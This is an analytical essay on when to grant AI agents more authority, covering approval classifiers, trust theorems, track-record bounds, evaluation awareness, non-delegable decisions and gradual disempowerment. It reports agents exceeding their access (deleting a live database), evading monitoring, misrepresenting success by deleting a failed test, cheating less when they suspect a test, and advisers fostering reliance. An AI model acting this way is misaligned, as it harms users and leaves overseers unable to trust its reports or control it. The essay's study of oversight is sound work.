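Automated review can reduce the number of approval requests people receive. Claude Code's classifier checks risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar system at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Those figures measure convenience and don't show how much harm the system prevents.

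A good filter also changes what a human should review. Suppose a free filter blocks 89% of bad database deletions and almost no good ones, which cuts the expected loss from mistakes from 6 to 0.66. If asking the engineer about a deletion counts as a loss of 1, asking about every remaining one wouldn't be worthwhile even if she never missed a mistake. She should see only the deletions that the filter blocks or can't judge.

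The 89% comes from planted commands that were clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

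## What evidence justifies giving an AI system more authority?

A company gives software more authority when it lets a filter replace most human approvals or raises an agent's spending cap from $500 to $5,000. It usually does this because the agent has done well so far. The strength of that reason depends on which decisions the agent has handled well and which ones the company now wants to hand over.

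### Accuracy, values and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation as a choice that a principal makes while unsure what the agent believes and wants. In this framework, the choice depends on the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its values (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its reach (the options it has that the principal lacks).

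A delegate's strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. People let financial advisers manage their savings, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more. Similarly, a delegate that tends to overspend can be worth using under a spending cap if it knows more than the person delegating.

Access to better options can also justify delegating a decision. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob hold the same beliefs, want the same thing and open a box whenever they expect it to pay. Alice has access to three boxes and earns an average of $0.67 per box, if the payoffs are in dollars. Bob has access to those three and two better ones, and averages $1.90. Alice should therefore let Bob choose, even if he charges her a fixed fee of up to $1.23 per box.

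Wider access can also let an agent do harm, as when the coding agent at PocketOS used an access token it had found to delete a live database. Giving an agent more access therefore changes which decisions it will face, so its accuracy on past decisions may not carry over to the new ones.

### Trust in every decision, and trust in one kind

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should be willing to hand over any decision at all. For an agent that shares the principal's values, they use a theorem that Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. Let X be any uncertain quantity, such as the profit from a deal. Let E_P be the principal's expectation and E_A the agent's. The principal totally trusts the agent if

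E_P[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every number t.

A person totally trusts an agent if, whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some value, she expects at least that value too. For example, if she learns that the agent expects a deal to earn at least $500, she must also expect it to earn at least $500. A theorem states that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent if and only if she totally trusts it.

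Herrmann and colleagues then prove a result for an agent whose values may differ. Let u measure how good an outcome is for the principal and v how good it is for the agent, and let k be a full description of what the agent believes and wants. Under some technical assumptions, including that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, the principal should delegate every decision if and only if, for any k and any two actions a and b,

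if E_P[u(a) | k] > E_P[u(b) | k], then E_A[v(a)] > E_A[v(b)].

If the principal would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must have the same preference. This condition applies to every pair of actions, so it allows almost no disagreement.

Trusting an agent with one kind of decision requires much less, as the paper's example of a bet on rain shows. A ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and doesn't yet know the ticket's price. The agent shares her values and will forecast either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, and is sure it will rain if the forecast is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. The agent buys the ticket if its forecast is higher than the price.

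| Price of the ticket | Her average profit if she decides | Her average profit if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| 45 cents | 5 cents | 27.5 cents |
| 55 cents | 0 | 22.5 cents |
| 90 cents | 0 | 0 |

The agent never does worse than she would, so she should delegate the bet whatever the ticket price. She would still disagree with some of its choices. For example, when the agent forecasts 60%, it turns down a 90-cent ticket that she thinks is certain to make 10 cents.

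This disagreement starts to matter once she delegates other bets. Suppose a seller offers a 90-cent ticket and refunds the price unless the agent's forecast is 60%. She should buy it, given her beliefs, because she will either make 10 cents or get her money back. But the agent would refuse the ticket when its forecast is 60%, which is the only case where she would make money. She can therefore trust the agent with ordinary bets on rain, but not with every bet.

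In this example only the beliefs differ, but the same can be true of values. An agent whose maker earns a commission on headphones may still be a good buyer of printer paper. A company therefore needs evidence about how an agent orders paper before letting it do so, but doesn't have to show that the agent is aligned in general.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the agent are both ideal Bayesians, meaning they hold consistent probabilities, update them correctly on new information and always choose the action with the highest expected value. They acknowledge that real AI systems rarely fit this description and that a neural network's preferences may depend on context. They argue that universal trust would be even harder to justify for such a system, because it is already so demanding for a consistent and transparent agent.

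That argument is convincing, but the same assumption makes the case for limited trust look easier than it is. The principal in the rain example knows exactly how the agent's forecasts relate to the weather. She would know much less if rewording the question could change a forecast from 60% to 40%. A principal with a real agent has to check its past decisions to learn how reliable it is.

### What a clean record shows

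Suppose an agent has made n purchases without a failure, and let p be its true failure rate. If the purchases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 100 clean purchases, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean purchases, or about four years at 20 a day. If the agent fails once along the way, the total rises to about 47,000 purchases.

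Copies of one model don't provide independent trials, so a company can't justify giving the model more authority simply by running thousands of copies for a week. If the errors in 10,000 decisions have a correlation of 0.01, those decisions provide about as much information on the failure rate as 99 independent decisions, by the variance formula for shared errors.

Someone also has to notice the failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. If a principal notices only half of an agent's failures, they need 60,000 purchases with no observed failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in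 10,000.

### When the record doesn't carry over

Showing that an AI system will avoid rare disasters requires too long a track record, and collecting that record may cause the disaster. Suppose an agent saves a company $1 per decision, but a failure would cost $10 million. The agent is worth using only if it fails less than once in 10 million decisions, and showing that would take 30 million decisions without a failure. If the agent actually failed once in a million decisions, the company could expect 30 disasters over that many decisions, though it would presumably stop using the agent after the first.

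An agent's record is also weak evidence of how it will perform under new conditions. After 30,000 grocery orders, a principal still doesn't know whether the agent can book flights. Raising a limit can itself change the conditions, because criminals have more reason to trick an agent that can spend $50,000 than one that can spend $50. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* makes a similar point about testing AI models before release. Developers can look for signs that a model will behave differently in real use, but they need data from real use to know whether those signs are reliable.

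When a developer updates a model, much of the agent's track record comes from the old version. If updates arrive every two months, an agent that makes 20 purchases a day makes only about 1,200 on each version. Even if none of them failed, that would only show that the failure rate is below 1 in 400.

Developers can recover some of this evidence by testing the new model on past work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has the new model respond to them. According to an accompanying post, *Predicting LLM safety before release*, OpenAI used this method to forecast which kinds of bad behaviour would become more or less common with GPT-5.4. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast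 based on deliberately difficult prompts.

This is useful evidence that an update has made something worse, but getting the direction of a change right doesn't show that the new rate is acceptable. The post describes agents that use tools as the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on files, accounts and services that the simulation has to imitate. OpenAI also notes that replayed conversations represent only risks common enough to appear in current use, so the method can't rule out a rare disaster either.

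### Agents that recognise a test

Tests let a principal look for dangerous mistakes without suffering the consequences. But the results are misleading if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, and current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

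That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do. Other evidence from 2026 suggests that some models do change their behaviour, though not always in the same direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the largest change, in a small experiment. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

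Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that guesses wrongly what its testers want may therefore look less safe than it is.

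*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found a weaker pattern. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of runs were unsafe when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of its other runs. But suspicion didn't seem to affect the results systematically. In one run, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right response to a simulated test, then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

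These differences matter when a principal counts tests as part of an agent's record. Suppose an agent passes 30,000 independent tests, which puts its failure rate in tests below 1 in 10,000. If it failed about five times as often in real use, as Fable 5.2 did without the added line, its real failure rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000.

Principals usually don't know how to adjust test results for a model's awareness of being tested, and the developer may not tell them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*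 (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Bad results deserve more weight than good ones. A developer might dismiss an attack during a test by arguing that the model believed the victims were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that belief, and often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

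A principal can test an agent on real work, which avoids many of the cues that reveal a test. For example, a hospital could have an agent recommend a dose for every patient while clinicians, who don't see the recommendations, decide as usual. Comparing the recommendations with the clinicians' decisions would show how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, without putting any patient at risk. It would show much less about rare mistakes, or about how the agent would behave if nobody else were deciding.

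### Widening a limit in steps

A principal can start with a low limit and raise it as the system's track record grows, rather than collecting all the evidence in advance. Herrmann and colleagues model this as a series of decisions in which the principal either decides alone or delegates, sees the result, and gradually favours whichever has worked better. In preliminary simulations, the principal tended to settle on the better choice. They consider this approach promising for repeated, low-stakes decisions but poorly suited to high-stakes ones, where a single bad result may be unacceptable.

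The 3/n bound gives one way to set the steps. Suppose a failed purchase loses the full amount, and the principal will accept an average loss of at most $1 per purchase even if the failure rate is at its upper bound. The spending limit is then $1 divided by the bound, or about n/3 dollars.

| Clean purchases | Upper bound on the failure rate | Spending limit per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | $10 |
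| 300 | 1% | $100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $10,000 |

Raising a spending limit tenfold without increasing the risk requires a record ten times as long. People tend to extend authority faster than this. Claude Code users, for example, turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience, but even 750 sessions without a serious failure would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 250. By this rule, a household whose agent places two orders a week would need almost three years to justify a $100 limit and almost 30 to justify $1,000. To set either limit sooner, it would have to rely on evidence from other users of the same model or accept a larger risk.

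The rule should also lower the limit when something goes wrong. If one of the 3,000 purchases fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.16% and the limit falls from $1,000 to about $630. A principal who raises the limit after good months but explains away each failure will end up with a higher limit than the record supports.

The calculation assumes that the agent is as reliable with large purchases as with small ones. A more careful principal would count only purchases close to the current limit, since 3,000 orders for printer ink provide little evidence of how well the agent would buy a $900 laptop. An agent that behaved well only when little was at stake would also reach a high limit, and the principal couldn't detect this from its record of small purchases.

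A fixed boundary doesn't depend on the agent's record. If a company never lets its agent delete the last copy of a file, it doesn't matter whether the agent's earlier deletions were representative. The disadvantage is that people keep doing the work even if the agent becomes better at it than they are.

Widening an AI system's authority in steps therefore makes sense where decisions are frequent, failures are visible and the principal can recover from the failures that occur along the way, as with buying office supplies. Where the principal couldn't recover from a single failure, a fixed boundary is better, because they can't safely collect the evidence that would justify moving it. A principal could also combine the two by letting a spending cap rise with the system's record, but never above the amount they could afford to lose in a single theft.

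### Who may move a limit

A principal may raise the cap on how much of their own money an AI system can spend whenever they like, even on weak evidence, but they have less right to relax a limit that protects somebody else, such as a block on sending customers' details to outside addresses.

People who ask for a higher limit for an AI agent often benefit because their work goes faster, while any loss may fall on another department. Someone who would have to answer for the loss should therefore decide whether to raise the limit, relying on logs and audits instead of the agent's own account of its work.

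Lowering a limit should be easier than raising it. An employee who sees an agent placing strange orders should be able to cut its cap immediately and explain afterwards, since the usual downside is a delayed purchase.

The agent's maker can also change a limit without changing the number or switch the user sees. If an update to Muse made "Allow Always" cover calendar invitations as well as Marketplace replies, Robb would have given away more authority without choosing to. The maker should ask users again before extending a setting they have already approved to anything new. An AI system must not be able to change the limits that bind it, no matter who else has the right to change them.

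## Are there decisions an AI system should never make?

A rule that stops an AI system from changing its own limits applies however well the system has performed. It makes the decision non-delegable, which means that a human must make it whatever the system's record or ability. People have proposed many other non-delegable decisions, from launching nuclear weapons to refusing someone a loan. They usually rely on one of four arguments:

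- **Competence:** the system isn't good enough.
- **Answerability:** someone must be able to answer for the decision if it goes wrong.
- **Human judgement:** the person affected has a claim to have another person consider their case.
- **Correction:** people must keep the power to reverse the system's mistakes.

Only the competence argument disappears as systems improve. The others support narrower rules than people tend to assume.

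### When the system isn't good enough

In 1980, US warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode to argue against giving up human control.

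The false alarm shows that nobody should have let those computers launch anything, but software can compare two warning systems too, so it doesn't follow that a human must always decide. If competence is the only reason to keep a decision for humans, that reason no longer applies once the system does better. Suppose clinicians choose the wrong dose in four of every 1,000 prescriptions and a system does so in one. Over a million prescriptions, keeping the decision for clinicians causes 3,000 extra errors, some of which will injure patients.

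The competence argument against automating nuclear launch could hold indefinitely, because nobody can safely collect the track record that would answer it. The best case for automation is that a leader may have only minutes to respond or may already be dead, so an automatic response would deter an attack more reliably. But real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. If one alarm in 100 is real and a system correctly dismisses 99% of the false ones, it will launch by mistake about as often as it launches in response to a real attack.

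In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement isn't a binding treaty. A draft defence bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A separate bill proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the draft wouldn't. An AI system could therefore assess a warning of attack and recommend targets, leaving a president a few minutes to approve. The system could then have much of the real authority over a decision that is formally the president's.

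### Who answers for a killing

Many people conclude that a human must make every decision to kill, because nobody can imprison a weapon's software or make it pay damages, however accurate it is.

US military policy doesn't go that far. The main rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, updated in January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains its categories. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

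The requirement doesn't put operators in constant control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level of judgement. Breaking Defense reported a statement, made when the update was released, that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also doesn't cover cyber capabilities. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the update for missing an opportunity to clarify ambiguous wording from the 2012 version.

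There are serious arguments for being flexible about whether a person must make each decision. An employer is answerable for an employee's work without making every decision in it, and a person could be answerable for an AI system's results in the same way. And if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, requiring a soldier to decide would make blame easier to assign but lead to more civilian deaths.

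This defence works only if the person who activates the weapon can foresee roughly what it will do. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one and break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. More accurate drones would be less likely to break those laws, but it would still be unclear whether the commander had approved the new attacks.

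Answerability is therefore a reason to limit how far a weapon can depart from what someone approved. A commander might authorise attacks on one formation, inside one area, for the next half hour, and the drones would have to return or get new approval if the formation broke up. This allows some delegation but rules out sending a weapon to look for "any hostile soldier".

The Senate draft would make responsibility easier to trace by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the military keep records of how targets were selected. In July, Liang said the bill's path through Congress was uncertain. President Trump separately ordered the Pentagon in June to revise the directive.

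A weapon's abilities don't determine how much authority it should have. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack without human help, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike.

### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, which can include being refused a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

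A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA said it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

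Since then, lawmakers have moved towards allowing more automated decisions. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the general restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation may let software decide if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and a routine signature shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that companies can use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

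The case for a right to a human decision is that a person can listen to an explanation the form had no space for, and can recognise when a rule doesn't fit the case. Even a more accurate system may not make an applicant feel heard. But many people would rather have a fair decision than a human one. An applicant refused by a prejudiced bank manager gains little from the manager being human.

A right to appeal to a human can preserve much of the benefit of both software decisions and human judgment. Suppose that among 1,000 creditworthy applicants, human staff would wrongly refuse 50 and software would wrongly refuse 20. If all 20 appeal and a human reviewer corrects half of those mistakes, 10 people remain wrongly refused. If only four appeal, and the reviewer again corrects half, 18 remain wrongly refused. That is still fewer than the 50 refused by human staff, but the difference between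 10 and 18 gives a company a strong reason to make appeals easy.

This claim belongs to the person affected, so they can give it up. A borrower who wants an answer in ten seconds can accept an automated decision, provided they could realistically refuse it. The argument therefore supports a right to demand a human decision, but seldom a ban on automated decisions for people who prefer them.

### Speaking for someone who can't

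People can't exercise that right after they lose the capacity to make decisions. Doctors and relatives may then have to decide whether the patient would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues asked 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore to train an AI agent to speak for them. Participants described the daily activities they valued, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life. For each, they chose whether they would want CPR, saw the agent's recommendation, and said whether they agreed with it. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, used their latest answers in the next round.

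Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so the agent matched their original choice only 56 times, or about 75%. It didn't need to know much about them to do that, since giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 choices, although nobody would have known beforehand which answers would be most common.

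The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret, because the agent may have helped people see what followed from their own values or talked them out of a choice they meant. One participant said it gave her words for what she was feeling, while another complained that it was too agreeable. An unconscious patient couldn't correct the agent in either case.

Relatives and other human proxies also misstate patients' wishes, in about a third of cases according to research cited by Sim and colleagues. One participant's mother had wanted a quiet death, but he panicked in her final hours and told the doctor the wrong thing. Another participant said she would trust the agent over relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to act for them. These experiences are a good reason to doubt that a human is always the safer choice, but a small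 workshop with imagined illnesses can't show that an agent would do better with real patients.

The claim to human judgement is harder to apply here because the judgement that matters most is the patient's own. An agent that tells a doctor "she refused CPR in writing last March" is passing on her decision, but if it infers from her love of hiking that she would refuse CPR after a stroke, it is making a new one. It would be reasonable to let an agent find and present a patient's recorded wishes, and even argue for them against the family, and to leave the decision to a human when those wishes don't settle the question. Sim and colleagues similarly think an advocate is more feasible over the next five to ten years than an agent with legal authority. In Singapore, doctors don't have to follow care plans or appointed proxies when deciding on resuscitation, so a doctor would decide in any case.

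### Keeping the power to say no

Mitchell and colleagues base their case against fully autonomous agents mainly on control. They compare five levels of system:

| System | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how it runs |
| Router | Which of the set paths to follow | What happens on each path |
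| Tool call | How to use a function | Which functions the program uses |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and earlier studies and considered how each level of autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy because a more autonomous agent can do more for its user, but many risks grow too. At the first four levels, developers control the code a system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around the block. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify this risk.

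Mitchell and colleagues also respond to people who want fully autonomous agents. Some hope that such agents would explain human intelligence or make up for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence to help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and assume that it would have to be autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence.

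"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy inconsistently, which makes its proposal hard to apply. In one place, a fully autonomous agent is any system that creates and runs new code, which coding agents now do routinely. In another, the system must do so "beyond predefined constraints". The second definition makes more sense, because a coding agent in a sealed test environment can write and run any code without escaping its developers' control. The paper's levels of autonomy also measure how much a system controls, not how much harm it can do. A router, which only chooses what a program does next, is at the second level even if its options are "wait" and "launch". A ban on full autonomy would therefore still let simpler systems make some of the most dangerous decisions.

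The concern about control is strongest for decisions that affect whether people can correct later ones. An AI company makes such a decision when it starts training a more capable model, releases one, or reduces monitoring of its agents. If an AI system with a hidden flaw approves its successor, the flaw may spread. If the system also approves weaker monitoring, the flaw may go undetected. Humans still make these decisions, although Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies may soon begin to delegate them to AI systems.

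Critics can reply that people who can overrule a system will do so when it is right. Suppose people wrongly overrule a good system in one of every 100 decisions, at a cost of $1,000 each time. Over 10,000 decisions, this costs $100,000. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the system has a flaw that will cause $50 million of damage unless someone stops it. The power to stop it is worth up to $500,000 on average, so it is worth keeping if people would have more than a one-in-five chance of preventing the damage. A tired reviewer who approves nearly everything wouldn't have that good a chance.

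A better AI system is less likely to have a flaw, which lowers the value of being able to correct it. But as people rely on the system for more decisions, a flaw can do more damage. People also have a claim to choose the aims of the institutions that govern them, even if a machine would choose well, and that claim doesn't depend on how likely a flaw is. These two reasons support reserving a short list of decisions for humans, such as whether to train, release or stop monitoring a powerful model, without requiring a human to approve every action. They also support giving the people who make those decisions enough time and independent evidence to refuse.

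### Who may draw the line

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

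An elected government shouldn't have to ask a supplier which lawful operations it may carry out, and a company that can change a model's behaviour could interfere with those operations. But a company can reasonably decline to sell a product for a use it considers too dangerous. A private contract is a weak way to set this boundary, because the government can look for another supplier, and the people a weapon might kill or a surveillance system might watch have no say in the contract. A legislature is better placed to set it, because its rules bind every supplier and voters can challenge them. "Any lawful use" protects the public only as far as the law does, and Directive 3000.09 prohibits very little.

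### When every delegation looks acceptable

A list of decisions reserved for humans can fail even if everyone obeys it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their society through many separate delegations, without any AI system disobeying its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. They give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less.

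AI could weaken the need for people in the economy, culture and government at the same time. A firm that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. As work moves to AI, people earn less and have less influence over what firms produce. The firms can use their profits to lobby for weaker regulation. If the state supports people who have lost their income, it gains power over them at the same time as it stops depending on their taxes.

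Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Replacing one of them with a reliable machine barely weakens this safeguard, and the machine may make fewer mistakes. But a government that replaces all of them no longer needs anyone's cooperation to use force.

The scenario is a chain of plausible steps without measured probabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki add that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. That is a demanding condition, but it can be hard to tell when a society is approaching it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control in the armed forces might go unnoticed until people have already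 given up their authority.

### Why checking each decision isn't enough

Suppose 100 hospitals share a pool of staff who can work out doses by hand when the software fails. A hospital that hands dosing to an AI system saves $50,000 a year on training but shrinks the pool. The first hospital to do this costs every hospital, including itself, $20 a year in expected harm. The second adds $40 per hospital, the third $60, and so on.

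Every hospital has a good reason to delegate, since even the hundredth saves $50,000 a year and adds only $2,000 to its own expected harm. But if all 100 delegate, together they save $5 million a year and suffer $10.1 million in expected harm.

Each new delegation harms the hospitals as a group by $2,000 times the number that have delegated, including the new one. After the 25th, that harm exceeds the $50,000 saving. If the hospitals stop there, they gain $600,000 a year overall. Evaluating one hospital's decision in isolation can't reveal this limit, however carefully evaluators examine the dosing system, because whether that hospital should delegate depends on how many others already have.

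Reliance can also build up within a single relationship. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who receives advice from an AI system and is always free to ignore it. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. If the system's messages encourage reliance at a rate η and the person regains independence at a rate δ, the share in the next round is

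(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

With η = 0.03, δ = 0.01 and no reliance at the start, the person follows the advice 3% of the time after one round and about 65% after 50, so a check after the first round would find almost nothing wrong.

Short tests can also miss the system's incentive to encourage reliance. In one of Oberman's worked examples, the adviser's best strategy involves building reliance in a 16-round session but not in a 15-round one. The model is deliberately simplified and covers advice, not delegated actions, and Oberman didn't test it on people. But it shows why checking a limit only once, at launch, can miss a loss of control that comes from continued use.

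### Limits on the total

A cumulative spending cap catches a series of purchases that a per-purchase cap would miss. A limit on total delegation would work similarly, but someone first has to decide what to count. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much those systems spend without supervision. For governments, they suggest tracking AI's role in the law, policymaking and the security forces.

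These measures would be easy to distort. A company might count a decision as human because a manager signed it, even if an AI system had in effect made it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone before autonomous agents do, and that the teams' work could drift away from human values even while humans remain on them. A count therefore has to depend on who had real authority, as the SCHUFA ruling does.

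Nobody knows where the limit should be, either. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question. They regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a limit the more it costs them. A country that adopts limits on its own may also lose ground to countries that don't. In the hospital example, each hospital outside the first 25 would give up at least $48,000 a year by obeying the limit, so a voluntary agreement probably wouldn't last.

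Oberman's results suggest that a fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control the person can lose, and that erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person rely on it. But neither measure restores control the person has already lost.

An organisation can measure its own dependence more directly by checking whether its people can still do the work without the AI system. The Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills. A hospital could have its clinicians set doses without the system for one week every few months, with a second clinician checking each dose. If they can't set doses safely, the hospital has delegated too much, even if every dose the system chose was correct.

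## Can principles be turned into rules that software can enforce?

An AI agent may act hundreds of times a day, and its limits have to work every time. Software can easily check each action against a spending cap, but before it can check one against a principle such as "never do permanent damage", someone has to decide what counts as permanent damage and how a program would recognise it.

### Rules and standards

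Lawmakers face a similar problem. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because lawmakers settle what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically take more effort to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, while standards tend to take more effort to apply, because everyone who wants to comply, and every judge, has to work it out again.

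Because rules take time to write, they suit decisions that are frequent and alike. Suppose a shop owner would need five hours to write a rule for refunds, and judging a refund without one takes three minutes. If applying the rule takes no time, it will have saved those five hours after 100 refunds. Now suppose suppliers propose unusual deals twice a year, and each takes 20 minutes to consider. A rule that took five hours to write would need seven and a half years to save that much time.

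A spending cap is a rule, but "ask before doing anything irreversible" is a standard that someone has to interpret each time. In a legal dispute, a judge eventually does this. An AI agent often has to decide for itself whether its next step is irreversible, before anyone else knows about the step. If it wrongly decides that the step is reversible, it doesn't ask, so the principal has no request to review. Recent tests give some reason to worry, because agents often failed to recognize that a step was permanent when nothing they could see suggested danger.

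Kaplow was writing about people, who need time and sometimes a lawyer to interpret a standard. A model can do it in seconds for almost nothing, which removes much of the usual case against standards. But the model may still interpret the standard wrongly or unpredictably, so a principal should choose between a rule and a standard mainly by how much harm a misreading could do.

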